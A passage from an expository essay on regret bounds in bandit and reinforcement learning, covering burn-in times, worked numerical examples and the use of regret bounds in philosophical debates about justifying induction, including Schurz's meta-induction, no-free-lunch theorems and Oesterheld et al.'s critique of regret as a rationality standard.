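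### Horizons that are too short for the theory

A minimum horizon like T₀ is often called a burn-in time. Burn-in times can be especially long in reinforcement learning, where an action affects both the reward and the situation, or state, in which the learner makes its next choice. Azar, Osband and Munos proved in 2017 that for a problem with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, regret after T steps is at most of order

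$$\sqrt{HSAT}+H^2S^2A+H\sqrt T.$$

The first term matches the best possible rate. The second doesn't grow with T, so people usually leave it out when they state the rate. For a small problem with 20 states, four actions and episodes of ten steps, the second term is 160,000. Even if we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound is vacuous for the first 176,000 steps, and the first term becomes the largest only after 32 million. Zhang, Chen, Lee and Du showed in 2023 that a more careful algorithm and proof can remove this burn-in. Up to logarithms, their bound after n episodes is the smaller of √(SAH³n) and the trivial limit Hn. In the same problem, it improves on the trivial limit after 800 episodes, or 8,000 steps, if we again ignore constants and logarithms.

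The horizon can also be too short because there are more arms than rounds. Suppose a learner has a million arms and 10,000 rounds, and the arms' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. UCB1 plays every arm once before repeating any, so it never repeats an arm here, and its regret is about 5,000. The worst-case rate √(KT) is 100,000, ten times the largest possible regret.

But this problem is easy. The learner can play each arm until it fails, then switch to a new one, and keep the first arm that succeeds 100 times in a row. An arm picked at random passes this test with probability 1/101, so the learner discards 100 arms on average, each of which fails once. An arm that passes has an expected failure rate of 1/102. Total regret is therefore at most about 100 + 10,000/102, or 198.

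The worst-case bound has to cover problems in which a single arm is better than all the others, and no learner can find that arm among a million in 10,000 rounds. In this problem, about one arm in a hundred has a success rate above 99 percent. A reasonable assumption about how common good arms are can therefore help far more than a better algorithm for the worst case. But the assumption needs its own evidence, because the same rule could search forever if no arm were good enough to pass the test.

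### When a bound deserves weight

A bound is most useful when its value at the actual horizon is below the loss from a plan that requires no learning. For two arms with a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, UCB1's bound is 737, while choosing arms by coin toss loses 500 on average. The version with a fixed confidence width described earlier has a bound of 396, so it guarantees an improvement over guessing. The budget must also be large compared with the cost of a single play, and any minimum horizon in the theorem must be known and shorter than the actual horizon.

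The bound also has to cover the algorithm someone intends to run. A designer who shrinks the confidence widths by a factor of 200 may be right to do so, but should then rely on tests of the modified algorithm instead of the bound. Those tests should include problems with small gaps, unlucky early results and changing conditions, where narrow widths are most likely to fail.

If the possible problems are few and well understood, simulation usually gives a better estimate than a bound. With two arms and rewards of 0 or 1, a designer can simulate a policy at the exact horizon for a fine grid of success rates and find the largest average loss. A bound is more useful when rewards may behave in ways that nobody thought to simulate. UCB1's bound, for example, holds for every reward distribution on [0, 1].

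Even a vacuous bound can help with design if its terms show what to change. For example, Li and Li's second term shows that a provider with room for fewer models can compensate by replacing them more often. For this purpose, the terms only need to change with the design roughly as actual regret does, which a designer can check in a small experiment.

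## Whether short-run guarantees help to justify a way of learning

Regret bounds also have a use in philosophy. David Hume asked what justifies our expectation that the future will resemble the past. Logic doesn't guarantee that it will, and arguing that such expectations have usually come true assumes that the past is a guide to the future. One modern answer is that induction, which extends observed patterns to new cases, will succeed if any method does. This answer is much stronger if induction succeeds within a stated number of predictions, and not only in the limit.

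### Reichenbach's rule and its rivals

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the classic version in the 1930s. His rule is to estimate an event's long-run frequency by its observed frequency, so 60 heads in 100 tosses give an estimate of 0.6. If the frequency approaches a limit as observations continue, the estimates converge to it, and if there is no limit, no rule can find one. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, quotes Reichenbach's comparison with a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else could.

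Wesley Salmon and others replied that infinitely many rules have the same property. One such rule estimates 0.9 for the first million observations, whatever they are, and uses the observed frequency from then on. Any other number could replace 0.9, so for every finite sample and every estimate, some convergent rule gives that estimate. The policy that wastes its first million rounds meets a long-run guarantee because of the same weakness. Sterkenburg concludes in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that if long-run success were enough to justify a prediction, every possible prediction would be justified in every round.

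Events can also be predictable without having a limiting frequency. Suppose runs of heads and tails alternate, each ten times as long as the one before. The share of heads then swings between about 9 and 91 percent forever, but anyone who knows the pattern can predict every toss. Reichenbach answered a similar objection about clairvoyants by saying that someone using induction would notice their success and rely on them, but he never worked out how.

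### Meta-induction

Gerhard Schurz used results from machine learning to develop this reply into a theorem. His method, meta-induction, applies induction to the track records of other prediction methods. In each round, m methods predict the next event with a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of rain. The learner sees these predictions, makes its own, and then sees what happens. Every prediction has a loss between 0 and 1, for example its distance from the outcome.

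The learner predicts a weighted average of the m predictions. A method whose losses so far add up to L gets a weight proportional to e^(−ηL), where η sets how fast weight moves to the more successful methods. The regret bound follows from the sum of these weights before the learner scales them to add up to 1:

1. The sum starts at m. After n rounds, it is at least e^(−ηL*), the weight of the best method, whose total loss is L*.
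2. In each round, the logarithm of the sum falls by at least η times the learner's loss, minus η²/8. This step requires the loss to be convex, which means that an average of several predictions never has a higher loss than those predictions have on average.
3. The total fall over n rounds is at most ln m + ηL*, so the learner's loss exceeds L* by at most ln m/η + nη/8.

With the best η, which is √(8 ln m/n), this gives

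$$\text{Regret}(n)\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{n\ln m}{2}}.$$

For ten methods, the regret bound is about 11 after 100 predictions and 107 after 10,000, or 0.11 and 0.011 per prediction. The proof assumes nothing about the events, so the bound holds in every possible world, even one where one of the ten methods is clairvoyant. Schurz's *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (2024) uses a version that doesn't require the number of predictions to be known in advance, and its bound is two and a half times as large.

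Some measures of loss allow much stronger bounds. Suppose the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Then a learner that starts with equal weights on m methods and updates them by Bayes's rule never has a regret above ln m, for much the same reason as the aggregating algorithm described earlier. With ten methods, the bound is about 2.3 at any horizon.

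The learner has to average because following the method with the best record can fail badly. Suppose one method always predicts 1 and another always predicts 0. If the learner must answer 0 or 1 by a fixed rule, some sequence of n events makes it wrong every time. One of the two methods is right at least half the time on that sequence, so the learner's regret is at least n/2. Choosing at random restores the bound on average, but only if the events don't depend on the random choice. Sterkenburg reports that Schurz prefers to avoid this assumption by using a group of forecasters, who divide their answers roughly according to the weights.

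The meta-inductive learner has two advantages over the learners described so far. Unlike a bandit learner, it sees how every method performed. With a thousand methods and 10,000 predictions, the regret bound above is 186, whereas the bandit rate √(KT) for a thousand arms is about 3,160, ignoring constants. It also has no budget, and a budget can make sublinear regret impossible when conditions change.

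### What the bound implies about the next prediction

The regret bound answers Salmon's objection for total loss. Over a million rounds, a forecaster that predicts arbitrarily can have a regret of a million, while the bound limits regret to 1,073 when there are ten methods.

A regret bound doesn't justify any single prediction, however. If we reverse the meta-inductive learner's prediction in round 5,000 only, its regret rises by at most 1, because the weights depend only on the other methods' losses and so nothing else changes. Its bound over 10,000 rounds rises from 107 to 108. If a bound of about this size justified a learner's predictions, it would justify both the original prediction in round 5,000 and its opposite.

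Sterkenburg suggests a stricter standard, which is to use the strategy with the smallest worst-case regret for the given methods and measure of loss. By this standard, the predictions of ordinary meta-induction are justified to the extent that its regret bound comes close to this minimum. The choice of strategy may not matter in practice, because all the good strategies make nearly the same prediction if one method has a large enough lead.

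### From meta-induction to ordinary induction

Hume asked about ordinary induction, which projects patterns in events, such as the sun rising every morning. Schurz adds to the theorem the observation that inductive methods have so far predicted better than their rivals. Meta-induction therefore favors them, and Schurz concludes that we are justified in favoring them too. The argument isn't circular, because the case for meta-induction is purely mathematical.

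Sterkenburg replies that the lead has to be very large. Suppose science has nine rivals, and its total loss over 100 predictions is 5 lower than each rival's. With the η used above, science gets 49 percent of the weight. If all nine rivals then make the opposite prediction, the weighted average is slightly closer to theirs. With a lead of 10, science gets 89 percent of the weight.

Sterkenburg argues that even such a lead justifies us in following science only "for now", since a rival may do better later. Schurz accepts that future evidence could overturn the justification, but replies that this is true of every scientific theory. He takes more seriously a related objection, that meta-induction recommends a prediction only for the next event. He extends the method to predictions about the distant future, which can support some general claims, but says that laws supposed to hold forever require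 further principles.

Henderson denies that the justification extends even to the next prediction. If a coin toss happens to give the same prediction as careful scientific reasoning, the agreement doesn't justify tossing coins. Henderson allows that justification can pass from one method to another if there is good reason to expect them to agree, for example because one is a rougher version of the other. But meta-induction succeeds by using the successes of methods like ordinary induction, while ordinary induction succeeds, if it does, because the world is regular in some respects. Schurz (2023), in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, agrees that the condition Henderson attacks is too strong, but says a much weaker one is enough.

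The regret bound can't settle this dispute, because it limits the loss of the weighted average but not the loss of any individual method in it. Someone who only wants good predictions can use the average without taking the second step, but Hume's question about ordinary induction then remains open.

### Which methods compete

Low regret means little if all the methods are bad. In a companion paper of the same title, Sterkenburg contends that the argument requires a kind of optimality that still holds as the pool of methods grows, since people can always propose new ones. Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, cites a theorem for growing pools, which holds if the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. The likely reason for this condition is that the bound per prediction in the formula above, √(ln m/2n), tends to zero only if ln m grows more slowly than n.

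A harder case comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A method could agree with science for 10,000 predictions and then predict the opposite. Until they diverge, the method and science have identical records, so meta-induction gives them the same weight. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, argues that meta-induction therefore fails to single out ordinary induction.

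Schurz replies that nobody has used such methods, and that people can keep track of only finitely many. He adds that a learner can compete with all methods that switch between a given set of basic ones, as long as the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of predictions. With ten basic methods and at most one switch in 10,000 rounds, there are about 900,000 combinations, and the formula gives a bound of 262, or 0.026 per prediction. If a method may switch in every round, there are 10ⁿ combinations and the bound is 1.07 per prediction, which is vacuous.

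A regret bound limits how much a few Goodman-style methods, which match science's predictions up to some point and then depart from them, can add to the learner's loss. But it gives no reason to believe one method over another when they first disagree. If the pool contains only science and one such method, the learner's prediction at that point lies halfway between theirs.

Bakshi also asks how to tell which methods count as inductive, which we must know before we can check their record. Sterkenburg avoids a definition by treating the scientific method as a single competitor of horoscopes and the like. Schurz and Thorn turn to John Norton's theory that local background facts make an inductive inference good. Bakshi objects that Norton's theory and meta-induction can disagree. Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystal form as barium chloride. Norton's theory counts this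 as a good inference because a known principle about crystals supported it. On a meta-inductive account it would have had little support, because it had no superior track record at the time.

### Disagreement about the past

Meta-induction takes track records as given, but people disagree about what happened. Pitts points out that the Stoics used meta-induction to defend divination as well as science, and finds similar reasoning in ancient Hebrew texts. Whether meta-induction favors science depends on which reports of past successes one accepts.

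Suppose everyone agrees that science got 30 of 100 predictions wrong. A believer counts 20 mistakes by an oracle, and a skeptic counts 40. With two methods, the formula gives the oracle 91 percent of the weight under the believer's count and gives science 91 percent under the skeptic's. The regret bound holds for each count.

Schurz replies that a record should count only if it is in a shared language of observation and comes from several independent observers. In his view, reports of miracles fail this test, and the reports of different religions also contradict each other. He says meta-induction rejects clairvoyance only because of its poor record, not because of any prior commitment to science. These standards for evidence are reasonable, but the regret bound doesn't justify them, so they need a separate defense. Pitts thinks accepting testimony takes judgment, and doubts that meta-induction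 escapes the subjectivity of Bayesian answers to Hume.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out any justification of this kind. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting each day from the days before. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in another three, and three in the last, so every rule averages 1.5 mistakes across the eight histories. David Wolpert, who proved such theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

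The same example shows how this fits with a regret bound. Suppose the benchmark is the better of two fixed methods, "always tasty" and "never tasty". The better one makes no mistakes in two histories and one mistake in the other six, or 0.75 on average. Every learner averages 1.5 mistakes, so every learner has an average regret of 0.75. But worst-case regret differs greatly between learners. A learner that first predicts "not tasty", and then always predicts the opposite of the previous day's outcome, has a regret of 3 if all the bowls are tasty. If only the second bowl is tasty, it makes one fewer mistake than the benchmark.

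Suppose a learner may give probabilities, and its loss each day is the distance between the probability and the outcome. One such learner gives a probability of ½ on the first day. On the second day, it gives a probability of ¾ to a repeat of the first day's outcome. On the third day, it gives another repeat a probability of 1 if the first two outcomes were the same, and otherwise returns to ½. Its regret is 0.75 in all eight histories. Every learner's regret averages 0.75 over these histories, so no learner can have a smaller worst case.

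A learner can protect itself against high regret without assuming that some histories are more likely than others. But a regret bound can't show that the learner's predictions will be better than guesses, and if all histories are equally likely, they won't be. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that treating all histories as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since the past then carries no information about the future. Schurz likewise sees no reason to accept this assumption, which gives probability zero to the infinite histories in which meta-induction does better in the long run than the methods it dominates, although there are uncountably many such histories.

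Wolpert (2023), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, answers that meta-induction is just an example of a known kind of "free lunch", which comes from correlations between the errors of different algorithms. He also criticizes Schurz for assuming that all frequencies of an event are equally likely, an assumption he says thousands of physics experiments contradict. Schurz denies having made that assumption, and the regret bound doesn't need it.

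Sterkenburg and Grünwald think a more modest justification is still possible. Many learning algorithms take both a model and data as input, and we can require them to do as well as possible relative to that model. The choice of model then needs its own justification, as the choice of methods does in meta-induction.

### When low regret is the wrong aim

All these arguments treat low regret as desirable. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, reject it as a standard of rationality for agents whose environment can predict them. In one of their problems, the first option always pays ½. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that takes the first option gets ½ when the second would have paid 1, and one that takes the second gets 0 when the first would have paid ½. Regret is ½ per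 round either way, so such an agent cannot be Hannan consistent.

An agent that can randomize independently of the payoffs can achieve low regret even here. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can almost always randomize this way, but find it implausible that rationality should require it.

In another problem, a version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can achieve low regret, but doing so lowers its reward. If the agent chooses the first option with probability p, that option gives a reward of ¼ + p/2 and the second gives p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option has a reward of ¾ and a regret of ¼ per round. One that always takes the second receives only ¼ per round but has no regret, because the first option would also have given ¼. Over 10,000 rounds, minimizing regret reduces total reward from 7,500 to 2,500.

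Philosophers disagree about the rational choice in Newcomb's problem, and some would defend the second option because it never gives a lower reward than the first. Oesterheld and colleagues also give a version in which both options always give the same reward. Every agent then has zero regret, but the reward still ranges from ¼ to ¾ depending on p.

These examples don't affect the earlier bounds for fixed reward distributions. In that setting, the benchmark's value doesn't depend on what the learner does, so lower regret always means higher reward. Lower regret need not mean higher reward when the environment responds to how the agent chooses, for example when two programs play against each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Oesterheld and colleagues note that regret-minimizing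 learners necessarily end up defecting.

Oesterheld and colleagues' own criterion uses only rewards the agent receives. The agent estimates its reward in each round and must not overestimate it on average in the limit. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a promised reward in each round. If a hypothesis's promised reward keeps exceeding the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing that hypothesis. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall between promised and received rewards in those tests keeps growing. In the first problem, such an agent learns to take the certain ½ in nearly every round. Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion ensures reasonable behavior only in the limit, so an agent could waste its first million rounds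 and still satisfy it.
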